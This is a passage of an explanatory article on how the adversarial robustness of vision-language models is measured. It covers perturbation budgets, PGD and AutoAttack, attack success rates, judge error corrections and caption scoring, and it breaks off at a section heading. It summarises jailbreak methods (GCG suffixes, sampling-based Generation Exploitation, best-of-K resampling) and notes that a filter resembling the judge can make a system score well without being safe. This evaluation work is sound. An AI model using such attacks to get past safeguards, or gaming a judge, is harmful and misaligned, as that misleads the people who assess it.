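# Measuring the adversarial robustness of vision-language models that answer in free text

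## What robust accuracy measures, and what changes when a model answers in text

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a machine-learning model change its output. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2014 (recounted in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, 2024). For most of the following decade, researchers studied it on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Such alterations also work on vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a text question and write a text answer. Robustness is harder to measure in a VLM than in a classifier, because someone must first decide which changed answers count as failures. VLM research adopted the classifier vocabulary anyway, which led to problems with many published figures.

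### Robust accuracy for a classifier

A digital photograph stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to any of these values, written as a fraction of 255. At ε = 8/255 a red value of 120 can move anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other value in the picture can move just as far at the same time. Call the image x, its correct label y, the classifier f and the alteration δ. Robust accuracy is then

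RA(ε) = P( f(x+δ) = y for all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε )

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest single change anywhere in the image and P is a probability over images. In words, it is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, attach a condition to the definition: the budget must be small enough that the true label stays the same. Without it, a model could lose points for noticing a real change in the picture.

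In a hypothetical set of ten images, the smallest perturbations that make a classifier err are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. The classifier gets the first image wrong without any perturbation, so ordinary accuracy is 90%. At ε = 4/255 four images fail, so robust accuracy is 60%. It falls to 40% at 8/255, where six fail, and to 10% at 16/255, where nine fail. A single published figure gives robust accuracy at only one value of ε.

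In practice nobody knows the smallest perturbations. Computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, so researchers run an attack and count the images that it makes the model misclassify. They usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the classifier's error and trims the result to fit the budget. Suppose PGD at 8/255 succeeds on the images with thresholds 1, 2 and 3 but fails on those with thresholds 5 and 7. The researcher would report a robust accuracy of 60% when the true value is 40%. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because every perturbation it finds is a real counterexample, but a better search might succeed where it failed. Certified methods, which prove that no perturbation within the budget can work, give a lower bound, often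 one far below the true value.

The upper bound can be very loose for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a defended classifier whose internal scores were so extreme that the gradients PGD depends on rounded to zero almost everywhere. Dividing all the scores by a constant gave PGD usable gradients and changed the measured robustness, even though it changed none of the classifier's decisions.

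### How classifier figures became comparable

Before 2020, researchers mostly chose their own attacks and settings for each paper, so a high robust accuracy could mean a strong defence or a weak attack. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack to address this. It is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune: two PGD variants that adjust their own step size, a method that searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, with a drop exceeding 10% for 13 models. They proposed it as the minimal test for any new defence, and explicitly not as a definitive one.

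RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built on top of it, fixed the remaining choices. It uses ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-sized ones. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, run an optimisation loop at prediction time, or contain any randomness. It excludes randomness partly because noise weakens standard attacks, and partly because a randomised classifier may label the same image differently on two runs, so robust accuracy no longer has the same definition. This rule would also exclude a VLM that samples its words.

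At the end of 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 listed an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% robust accuracy. The best defended model had a robust accuracy of 65.87%. In a later copy of the project's documentation, in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* entry, the top model has 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports mean robust accuracy across all 186 models in four of the leaderboard's tracks, including 53.44% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 46.69% on ImageNet at 4/255. Even in this benchmark, the same model can have two different scores. Bunzel gives the most robust CIFAR-10 model 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the Ecosyste.ms copy lists it second, at 73.10%. RobustBench publishes the lowest robust accuracy found by any evaluation, so a stronger outside attack would probably explain the gap.

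Results still depend on the choice of attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, one of several 2026 papers that still use PGD and AutoAttack, compares the two in a supplementary table for the same classifiers on the same 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. One wide residual network scores 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while a small transformer scores 46.0% and 43.1%. The transformer ranks lower under PGD but higher under AutoAttack, though its lead there is only seven images.

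Both tools remain the common standard in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) both describe AutoAttack as the reference benchmark's current tool. Scionis, Melis and colleagues would like to replace it, mainly because of the single budget. When they varied ε, each of their ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking. They also object that AutoAttack doesn't measure how far it falls short of the worst case. To estimate the shortfall, they pooled many attacks and compared AutoAttack with the pool's best result across all budgets. For perturbations of the kind defined above, AutoAttack achieved between 98.3% and 99.9% of what the pool achieved on each of 30 models. This is somewhat reassuring, though an attack outside the pool could still do better.

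Classifier robustness can be measured reasonably well. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that robustness to small perturbations is still largely an open problem after a decade, but that everyone could at least agree on what counted as a success.

### What the definition loses when the output is text

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector, usually a small network, converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model reads the converted image and the user's question, then writes an answer one word-piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) write the whole system as a function from an image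 and an input text to an output text, and note that this function may be random.

The budget still applies to a VLM, since the image is still a grid of pixel values, but the condition f(x+δ) = y can't be used unchanged. A classifier's output and the correct label both come from a finite list, so a computer can check whether they match. A VLM can write any text, and for nearly any photograph many different answers are correct. "A van", "a white delivery van" and "a vehicle parked near a river" may all describe the same picture truthfully. So y has to become a set of acceptable answers, and deciding which borderline answers belong in it takes judgement.

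Robustness also depends on the question. An adversarial image that ruins the answer to "What is in this image?" may leave the answer to "What colour is the van?" intact. Zhang and colleagues treat success across many prompts as a separate property that an attacker has to work to achieve. A study therefore measures a VLM's robustness only on the questions it asks. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, used "what is the content of this image?" as the fixed default question in their main comparison.

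Whether the budget is still harmless also depends on the question. A change of 8/255 cannot turn a van into an ambulance, but it could erase faint lettering on the van's side, because two neighbouring pixels that differ by 16 steps or less can each move up to eight steps and become identical. If the question is about the lettering, a changed answer may correctly describe the changed picture. Croce and colleagues chose their budgets to preserve a classifier's label, and those budgets are not guaranteed to preserve the answer to every question.

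When a VLM samples its answers, it may answer the same question about the same image correctly four times out of five. The formula has no way to score an image that the model gets right only some of the time, and how to treat repeated samples is a separate statistical question. Researchers can remove most of the variation by making the model always choose the most probable next token, but then they are testing a setting that users may never encounter.

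Lastly, a classifier always returns one of its labels, whereas a VLM can decline to answer or produce garbled text. Such outputs don't describe the image incorrectly, but they are useless to the person who asked.

### Three kinds of success and two kinds of access

Studies of VLMs usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts or attack goals that count as successful under a stated scoring rule. There are three types of scoring rule.

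**Untargeted success** means that the answer becomes wrong, or different in any way, depending on the definition. Zhao and colleagues describe an untargeted goal as causing a wrong caption or answer, while Zhang and colleagues describe it as pushing the output as far as possible from the model's original output. The two definitions are equivalent for a classifier that labeled the original image correctly, because any other label is wrong. They differ for text, because a reworded answer can still be correct, and an attack can push a model that misread the clean image into a correct answer.

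**Targeted success** means that the answer contains what the attacker chose in advance. This is a more demanding goal. The evaluator must still decide how closely an answer has to match the target, although having a definite target makes scoring look easier. Zhao and colleagues use text-matching measures, which return a degree of similarity instead of the yes or no used in the classifier literature.

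**Compliance success**, commonly called a jailbreak, means that the model carries out a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Rando and colleagues stress that "harmful" has no formal definition. They also explain why the perturbation budget matters much less here than it does for classifiers. Getting a classifier to label a cat as a dog only counts as a successful attack if the picture still shows a cat, so these attacks need a limit on how much the picture changes. Instructions for a weapon are unwelcome whatever the picture shows, so many jailbreak studies set no limit on the input. Their success rates can't be compared directly with results measured under a budget of 8/255.

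The meaning of a result also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the researcher computes the perturbation with full access to the tested model's weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, the researcher computes it on other models that are open, called surrogates, then tries the image on a model whose weights are hidden. Zhao and colleagues built images against CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with captions, and BLIP, an open captioning model, and tried them on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and other VLMs. They note that transfer depends heavily on how similar the surrogate is to the tested model. A low success rate from a transfer attack may therefore mean only that the two models were too different. The attack still gives a valid bound on robustness under the study's success rule, but that bound is likely to be looser than one from a good white-box attack.

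"Black-box" is the usual label for attacks on hidden models, but papers define it differently. Zhao and colleagues count an attacker who sends the model many queries and learns from the replies as black-box. Zhang and colleagues call that attacker gray-box and keep "black-box" for pure transfer attacks.

### One photograph, six answers

Suppose a photograph shows a white van beside a bridge. The question is "What is in this image?", and the VLM's answer to the unaltered photograph is "A white van parked beside a bridge." An attacker wants the model to report an ambulance. Six attempts on the photograph, all within the same budget, produce six answers:

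- a paraphrase: "A white van standing next to a bridge."
- a vaguer true answer: "A parked vehicle."
- one wrong detail: "A red van parked beside a bridge."
- an unrelated scene: "Two dogs playing on a beach."
- a refusal: "I'm sorry, I can't help with this image."
- the target: "An ambulance parked beside a bridge."

How many of the attempts succeeded depends on the rule.

| An attempt succeeds if the answer… | Paraphrase | Vaguer | Wrong detail | Unrelated | Refusal | Target | Successes |
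|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains "ambulance" | | | | | | yes | 1 |
| names a different main object | | | | yes | | yes | 2 |
| states anything false about the photograph | | | yes | yes | | yes | 3 |
| is false or gives no description | | | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| leaves out "white", "van" or "bridge" | | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| differs in wording from the original answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 |

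The same six answers give an ASR of 17% under the first rule and 100% under the last. Each rule has a rationale. The first fits an attacker who needs that one word to appear. The fourth is perhaps the closest to what a user would call a failure, and the fifth is a crude way to grade an answer against a reference. The last applies a classifier's exact-match test to text, and it would be a poor choice for a model that samples, because the wording can change even when the image hasn't. Many studies replace these yes-or-no rules with a caption or similarity score, and the threshold they choose then determines what counts as a successful attack. The person or program that applies the rule, called the judge, will also misread some answers.

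A classifier limited to the labels "van", "ambulance" and "dog" would have avoided most of these ambiguities because it must choose one of the three. The paraphrase, the vaguer answer and the red van would all have become "van", and a refusal would have been impossible. In text, the refusal is the hardest of the six responses to score. The fourth rule counts it as a success for the attacker, who has stopped the model from doing its job. If the question had asked for something dangerous, the same refusal would have been correct, and a study of compliance would have recorded a failed attack.

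## Theory: what an attack success rate estimates

The definition of robust accuracy still works for a VLM if we score each answer with a rule, instead of checking it against a correct label, and average the scores over sampled answers, instead of using a single output. This gives a precisely defined quantity that an attack success rate could estimate. Published rates often estimate something else, so two studies can report very different numbers for equally robust models.

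### A definition for sampled answers

Let x be an image and q a question about it. Let s be an ideal criterion that equals 1 for any answer a that really is a success for the attacker, and 0 for any other answer. The attack success probability at budget ε is then

α(ε) = E_{x,q} [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} E_{a ~ M(x+δ, q)} [ s(a; x, q) ] ]

where M(x+δ, q) is the model's probability distribution over answers and E stands for an average. The formula is easiest to read from the inside. The inner average is the share of sampled answers that succeed for one altered image. The maximum selects the perturbation with the highest share, and the outer average covers all the images and questions of interest. Robustness is 1 − α(ε).

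A classifier that always gives the same image the same label has an inner average of either 0 or 1. For such a classifier, 1 − α(ε) equals the robust accuracy RA(ε) if s counts every wrong label as a success. A VLM's inner average can fall between 0 and 1. If the worst perturbation of the van photograph makes the model report an ambulance in three answers out of ten, that photograph enters the outer average as 0.3. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that robustness is hard to define for language models partly because it involves whole distributions of possible answers.

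The budget also allows the image to be left unaltered, so under an untargeted criterion a wrong answer to the clean image counts towards α(ε). If a model answers incorrectly on 20 of 100 clean images and an attack causes wrong answers on 40 of the other 80, the success rate is 60% over all 100 images but 50% over the 80 the model first answered correctly. Either rate is reasonable to measure, but the two are not comparable.

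As with classifiers, an attack may miss the worst perturbation, so even with perfect scoring and unlimited images, the measured rate would approach only a lower bound on α(ε).

### One answer or any of K answers

Many studies sample K answers and count the goal as met if at least one succeeds. If each answer succeeds independently with probability p, all K fail with probability (1−p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^K. For the van photograph, where p = 0.3, the probability of at least one success in ten answers is 97%.

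The worst perturbation for a given image is the same under both ways of counting, because 1−(1−p)^K rises whenever p does. The averages over images can nevertheless rank two models in opposite orders, as in this hypothetical case with 100 images:

| | Success probability per answer, at the worst perturbation | Average over single answers | Any success in 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% on every image | 10% | 65% |
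| Model 2 | 100% on 20 images, 0% on the other 80 | 20% | 20% |

Model 1 is more robust for a user who asks once, but Model 2 is more robust against an attacker who can ask repeatedly and recognise the desired answer. "Worst perturbation on average" and "any bad answer in K draws" are different quantities, so collecting more data will not make them converge.

### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework for this problem. It draws on social science, where researchers have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy. In its terms, a reported success rate is an estimate, and the quantity the researcher wants to know is the estimand. Similarly, if 65% of treated patients in a clinical trial are alive after three years, that figure estimates survival in a wider population of patients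 who never took part.

To define the estimand, a researcher first specifies a threat model with three parts. The ideal criterion s defines what counts as a success. A distribution of goals describes what the attacker wants to achieve; in a VLM study, a goal would be an image, a question and sometimes a target answer. The conditions cover what the attacker knows and may do, such as the perturbation budget and whether the attack is white-box. The researcher must also decide how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because it usually refers to the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that succeed. Giving each goal more attempts therefore raises the rate even if the attack is no better.

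In practice, the experiment replaces s with an actual judge J and the distribution of goals with a finite set of test items.

On this account, two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions, neither of which a confidence interval guarantees. **Conceptual coherence** means that comparing the estimands would support the claim at issue. For example, one treatment's two-year survival rate can exceed another's three-year rate without the first treatment being better, however many patients took part. **Measurement validity** means that the experiment measures its estimand, which requires a judge that agrees closely with s and test items that represent the intended goals.

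A precise definition of undesirable behaviour can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. A string search would judge every answer correctly, but the resulting success rate would not measure safety.

### What repeated sampling does to a rate

The case studies in *Comparison requires valid measurement* examine text-only chat models and define attack success as compliance. The arithmetic applies to any model that samples its answers, including a VLM, but the success rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models or definitions of success.

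Huang and colleagues (2023) compared two jailbreak methods on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open language model. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples its words. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds an optimised string of characters to the request. They reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

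Generation Exploitation's success rate is close to a best-of-392 rate, while GCG's is a single-shot rate. Generation Exploitation sampled eight answers under each of 49 configurations, for 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge assessed only that one. GCG produced one answer per request, after 500 optimisation steps.

If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 392 answers succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. A 0.56% chance per answer on every request would be enough to produce a success rate of 0.89. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have scored GCG on 392 of the strings it tried during optimization.

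They also repeated the sampling experiment, drawing 49 answers per request from each of the 49 configurations. The single-shot rate stayed at around 0.2 for most configurations, below the 0.31 that GCG achieved, although the two numbers come from separate runs. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, a setting that makes less probable words more likely to appear. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one, which added up over 49 draws. The single-shot rate of the smaller 7-billion-parameter chat model did rise more clearly, so temperature probably has some effect on that model even without repeated sampling.

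In another case, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but gave the unaltered requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 unaltered requests and sampled 50 answers to each from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, at a high temperature. Resampling alone reached a success rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

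This is good evidence that a best-of-50 rate needs a best-of-50 baseline, but 0.83 isn't a reliable measure of how dangerous the model is. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from the original study, and they set judge error aside in this part of their argument. They also found that many of the 160 requests weren't harmful, so some of the successes counted in the 0.83 are presumably ordinary answers. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the "political activities" category, they judged that complying with only one would clearly violate the relevant usage policy. They considered seven borderline and two clearly harmless.

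The formula 1−(1−p)^K applies to each goal separately. Putting the average success rate into it gives too high a result unless every goal is equally easy. Model 2 in the table above has an average of 20%, for which the formula gives 89% in ten draws, but the true figure is still 20%. A single-shot rate alone therefore can't be converted into a best-of-K rate, or vice versa.

An attack with several variants has more than one success rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes the success rate of the best single variant, the mean over all variants, and the share of goals that at least one variant meets (union coverage). Suppose one variant breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten, another breaks images 3 to 6, and a third breaks only image 9. The best variant achieves 40%, the mean is 30% and the union is 70%. AutoAttack reports the union over its four attacks,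 which is appropriate for a deterministic classifier because one wrong label proves that an attack succeeded on that image. In a VLM study, the union also counts any goal for which the judge wrongly recorded a success.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use the label "Top-1" for goals met by any variant and others use it for the best single variant, so the label alone doesn't show which one a study used.

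### How judge errors change the measured rate

So far the judge has been perfect. To see what an imperfect one does, take a study that scores one answer per goal. A share α of the answers are real successes, and the judge marks a fraction TPR (the true positive rate) of them as successes. The remaining share, 1 − α, are real failures, and the judge wrongly marks a fraction FPR (the false positive rate) of those. Adding the two groups gives the expected measured rate:

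E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The expected measured rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. Those numbers imply the following error rates:

| Per 100 answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
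| Real successes marked as successes | 38 | 45 |
| Real failures marked as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Answers judged correctly | 80 | 80 |

The entire difference comes from the judge, but a reader would conclude that System B is considerably less safe. The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is the same on both systems.

Judges behave differently on different systems. One team of jailbreak researchers noticed that both of their judges often mistook a particular safe response style of Claude 2.1 for compliance, which rarely happened with other models. A defence can also change how a judge behaves. Rando and colleagues warn that a system whose output filter resembles the judge may achieve a near-perfect score without being safe. In the formula, TPR is close to zero for the remaining harmful answers because the filter has removed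 those the judge would have caught.

Whether the measured rate is too high or too low depends on α. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two errors cancel when α equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 40% for System A and 75% for System B. Below this value the measured rate is too high on average, and above it too low. A judge with System B's error rates would give a completely robust model a success rate of 30% and a completely broken one 90%, compressing the full scale from 0% to 100% into that range.

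### Recovering α, and when this fails

If TPR and FPR are known, solving the equation for α gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language-model judges. The correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for System B, so the false difference between them disappears.

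In practice, researchers estimate TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The correction then fails in several situations.

If TPR equals FPR, the judge labels real successes and real failures as successes at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information about α and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore states the correction only for judges with a TPR above their FPR. When the difference is positive but small, the correction amplifies errors in the measured rate. With TPR = 0.55 and FPR = 0.45, an error of one percentage point in that rate becomes an error of ten points in α. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable in such cases and its uncertainty can increase sharply.

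The correction can also make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates were measured on answers unlike the ones being scored. Suppose a researcher measures TPR and FPR on System A and applies them to System B. The corrected rate for B is then (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%. Using B's error rates for A gives 27%. Both true values are 50%, so the uncorrected figures of 46% and 60% were much closer. Lee and colleagues prove that their version of the correction still works when the calibration and test sets have different shares of real successes, but only if the judge's two error rates are the same in both. That assumption is especially open to doubt in an adversarial study, because an attack can produce answers unlike any in the calibration set.

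The corrected value is sometimes impossible, as when a measured rate of 25% with an FPR of 30% gives α = −8%. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1, but a clearly negative estimate usually means that the FPR is wrong for these answers.

The formula in this form doesn't apply to best-of-K scoring either, because the judge has K chances to make a mistake on each goal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the probability of at least one false positive as 1−(1−f)^K, where f is the false positive rate per answer and mistakes are independent. With f = 1%, a perfectly robust model would appear broken on 39% of goals after 50 draws and on 98% after 392. A false positive rate of about 3.5% could produce the 0.83 from the resampling experiment with no real successes. There is no reason to think that this happened, and real mistakes are rarely independent, since a judge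 that misreads one refusal will probably misread an identical one too. But a best-of-K rate is hard to interpret when the false positive rate is unknown.

### The loss of the lower bound

With an exact criterion, even a weak attack is informative, because its success rate is a lower bound on vulnerability for the images tested. False positives remove this guarantee. Suppose a VLM's true α(ε) is 20% and a weak attack achieves 10%. A perfect judge would report 10%, a valid lower bound. A judge with System B's error rates would report 0.90 × 10% + 0.30 × 90% = 36% on average, well above the true 20%. The weak attack lowers the reported rate while the judge's false positives raise it, and we can't tell from that rate alone which effect is larger. False negatives alone would leave the bound valid but looser, because the judge would miss some real successes.

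*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges for text-only jailbreaks, corrects the measured rate by multiplying it by judge precision, the share of answers marked as successes that really are successes. With one answer per goal, the product equals TPR·α, which can't exceed α. Systems A and B would get 38% and 45%, both below the true 50%. The corrected rate is again a lower bound on average if precision is measured on the same kind of answers, but it still makes B look worse than A.

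A person can also check every answer that the judge marks. If the person's verdicts agree with s, the confirmed successes again form a lower bound. With repeated sampling, however, the judge may influence which answers the person sees. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes sampling that stops at the first answer the judge marks. If that answer is a false positive, the researcher never generates the later answers, some of which might have been real successes.

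### Sampling error

Even if the judge makes no errors, an attack success rate is uncertain because it is measured on a limited number of images. A common way to calculate a 95% interval is to add about 1.92 imaginary successes and 1.92 imaginary failures, which works better than using the raw proportion when the sample is small. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images, the adjusted proportion is 61.92 / 103.84, or 59.6%, with a margin of 9.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 50% to 69%. With 600 successes in 1,000 images, it would run from about 57% to 63%. Two models with attack success rates of 60% and 52% on 100 images each may well be equally robust.

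This interval describes one attack on one kind of image and question. It doesn't account for stronger attacks or judge error. If System B's judge had labeled the 60 successes, the corrected estimate of α would be about 50%. The correction also divides by TPR − FPR = 0.6, which widens the margin of error, and uncertainty in the two error rates widens it further. With a calibration set of 100 real successes and 100 real failures, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval of roughly 31% to 68%.

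The corrected interval is wider, but it reflects the uncertainty more accurately. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, which used 1,000 test answers and a judge with the same error rates, the ordinary interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, except where the two kinds of error cancelled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. A researcher who can afford human labels could instead use them to score test answers directly. When Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, direct human scoring gave the more precise estimate for all seven judges tested.

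Answers about the same image aren't independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of answers. Survey statisticians calculate it by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per group (here, per image) and ρ is the correlation within a group. Ten questions about each of 100 images give 1,000 answers, but if ρ = 0.1, these are only as informative as about 526 independent answers.

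### Zero successes and rare events

If an attack fails on all 100 images, its true success probability could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the result doesn't rule out a 3% success probability at the usual 95% level. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in n independent trials give an upper limit of about 3/n. An imperfect judge raises the limit, because some of the answers it marks as failures may be successes. If the judge detects 76% of successes (its true positive rate, or TPR), the limit for 100 images rises to nearly 4%.

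Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such results can show about rare harms. The paper is a preprint from a security firm's research lab and uses text benchmarks. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, but it gives useful sample sizes. A model that produces harmful output on 1% of prompts has a 0.5% chance of completing a 520-prompt benchmark without a failure. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 59%. To keep that chance below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts for the 1% rate and about 3,000 for the 0.1% rate.

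Kaur also asks how much a clean result should shift belief from a given harm rate towards half that rate. Zero failures in 520 prompts are about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. When the higher rate is below about 0.13%, a single failure in the 520 prompts is more informative than a clean result. Above that, the clean result is more informative. If the higher rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean run of 100,000 prompts can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

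Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more data than setting an upper limit on the rate of one. Kaur estimates that an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

These limits assume independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge that marks borderline answers will find a higher rate and may make a rare category common enough to measure, but only by changing what counts as harm. Kaur also warns that an expert who tries 100 attacks, each informed by the last, has run one campaign, and that counting it as 100 independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. The limits also apply only to the kind of input tested, so zero failures on one set of prompts place no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use unless the evaluator can show that the test prompts are similar to ordinary ones.

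The model card for Claude 2, a language model that Anthropic released in 2023, shows how the choice of trial changes the estimand. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many were harmful. A user receives one response at a time, but the published numbers don't give the rate at which a single response is harmful.

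## Experiments with full access to the model, scored against reference answers

In the experiments closest to classifier testing, researchers attack an open VLM using its own gradients, then compare its answers with reference answers that people wrote in advance. The pixel budget, the attack algorithm and the worst-case reasoning carry over from classifier testing. The score is new because it has to measure how well the model's answer agrees with several reference answers. Researchers need the model's weights, so they can't use this method on closed commercial models.

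### How the attack works

Against a classifier, PGD increases the error on the correct label. Against a VLM, it increases the error on a reference answer. Let y₁, …, y_T be the word-pieces of that answer, x the image and q the question. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

L(δ) = − Σ_t log P( y_t | y₁ … y_{t−1}, x+δ, q )

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word-piece after the ones before it. L is large when the reference answer has become improbable. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired text and minimises L instead.

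The attack optimises L, but the researcher scores the text that the model writes. A perturbation might make "A white van parked beside a bridge" very improbable, so that the model instead writes "A white van standing next to a bridge". L has gone up, but the answer is still right. Much of the protocol below deals with this mismatch.

### CIDEr and VQA accuracy

Researchers usually score captions with CIDEr, a measure of weighted word overlap that Vedantam and colleagues published in 2015. In simple form, the score of a caption c with m reference captions r₁, …, r_m is

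CIDEr(c) = ¼ Σ_{n=1…4} (1/m) Σ_j cos( g_n(c), g_n(r_j) )

Here g_n(c) is a vector with one entry for each run of n consecutive words in the caption. Each entry is the number of times the run occurs, multiplied by a weight that is larger for runs that appear in the references of few other images, so "van" counts for more than "a". The cosine is 1 if two captions have the same runs in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The standard software also lowers the score of captions that are much longer or shorter than the references. It multiplies the result by ten, and papers report that as a percentage, so the maximum is 1,000. A score of 120 is typical for a good model.

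To see what CIDEr does with the van photograph, suppose there is one reference, "A white van parked beside a bridge." Give the single words "a" and "an" a weight of zero and everything else the same weight, and ignore the length penalty. The six answers then score as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | True of the photograph? | Single words only | Runs of one to four words |
|---|---|---|---|
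| "A white van standing next to a bridge." | yes | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| "A parked vehicle." | yes | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| "A red van parked beside a bridge." | no | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| "Two dogs playing on a beach." | no | 0 | 0 |
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with this image." | no description | 0 | 0 |
| "An ambulance parked beside a bridge." | no | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The accurate paraphrase scores less than half as much as the caption with the wrong colour, and less than the ambulance caption the attacker wanted. Real weights would probably help the paraphrase, since "van" is a rarer word than "beside". Several references would probably help too, since one of them may well say "next to". But CIDEr would still measure shared wording, and a single false word can be a small part of a caption.

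An attack that searches for low scores will also tend to find accurate captions that CIDEr scores too low. This matters most when the drop in score is moderate. When the average over hundreds of images is close to zero, the captions share almost no wording with the references, and paraphrasing is unlikely to explain the drop.

For short answers, researchers use VQA accuracy, which Antol and colleagues introduced in 2015. Ten people answer each question, and a model's answer a gets

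accuracy(a) = min( k/3, 1 )

where k is the number of people who gave the same answer. The official version averages this over the ten ways of leaving one person out, which gives 30%, 60% and 90% for one, two and three matches and 100% for four or more. If the question is "What colour is the van?" and seven people wrote "white", two "cream" and one "grey", then "white" scores 100%, "cream" 60% and "grey" 30%. "Off-white" scores zero, like "purple". So does a correct full sentence such as "The van is white", because it doesn't match any of the short answers. Evaluators therefore prompt the model for a word or phrase.

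### The Robust CLIP protocol

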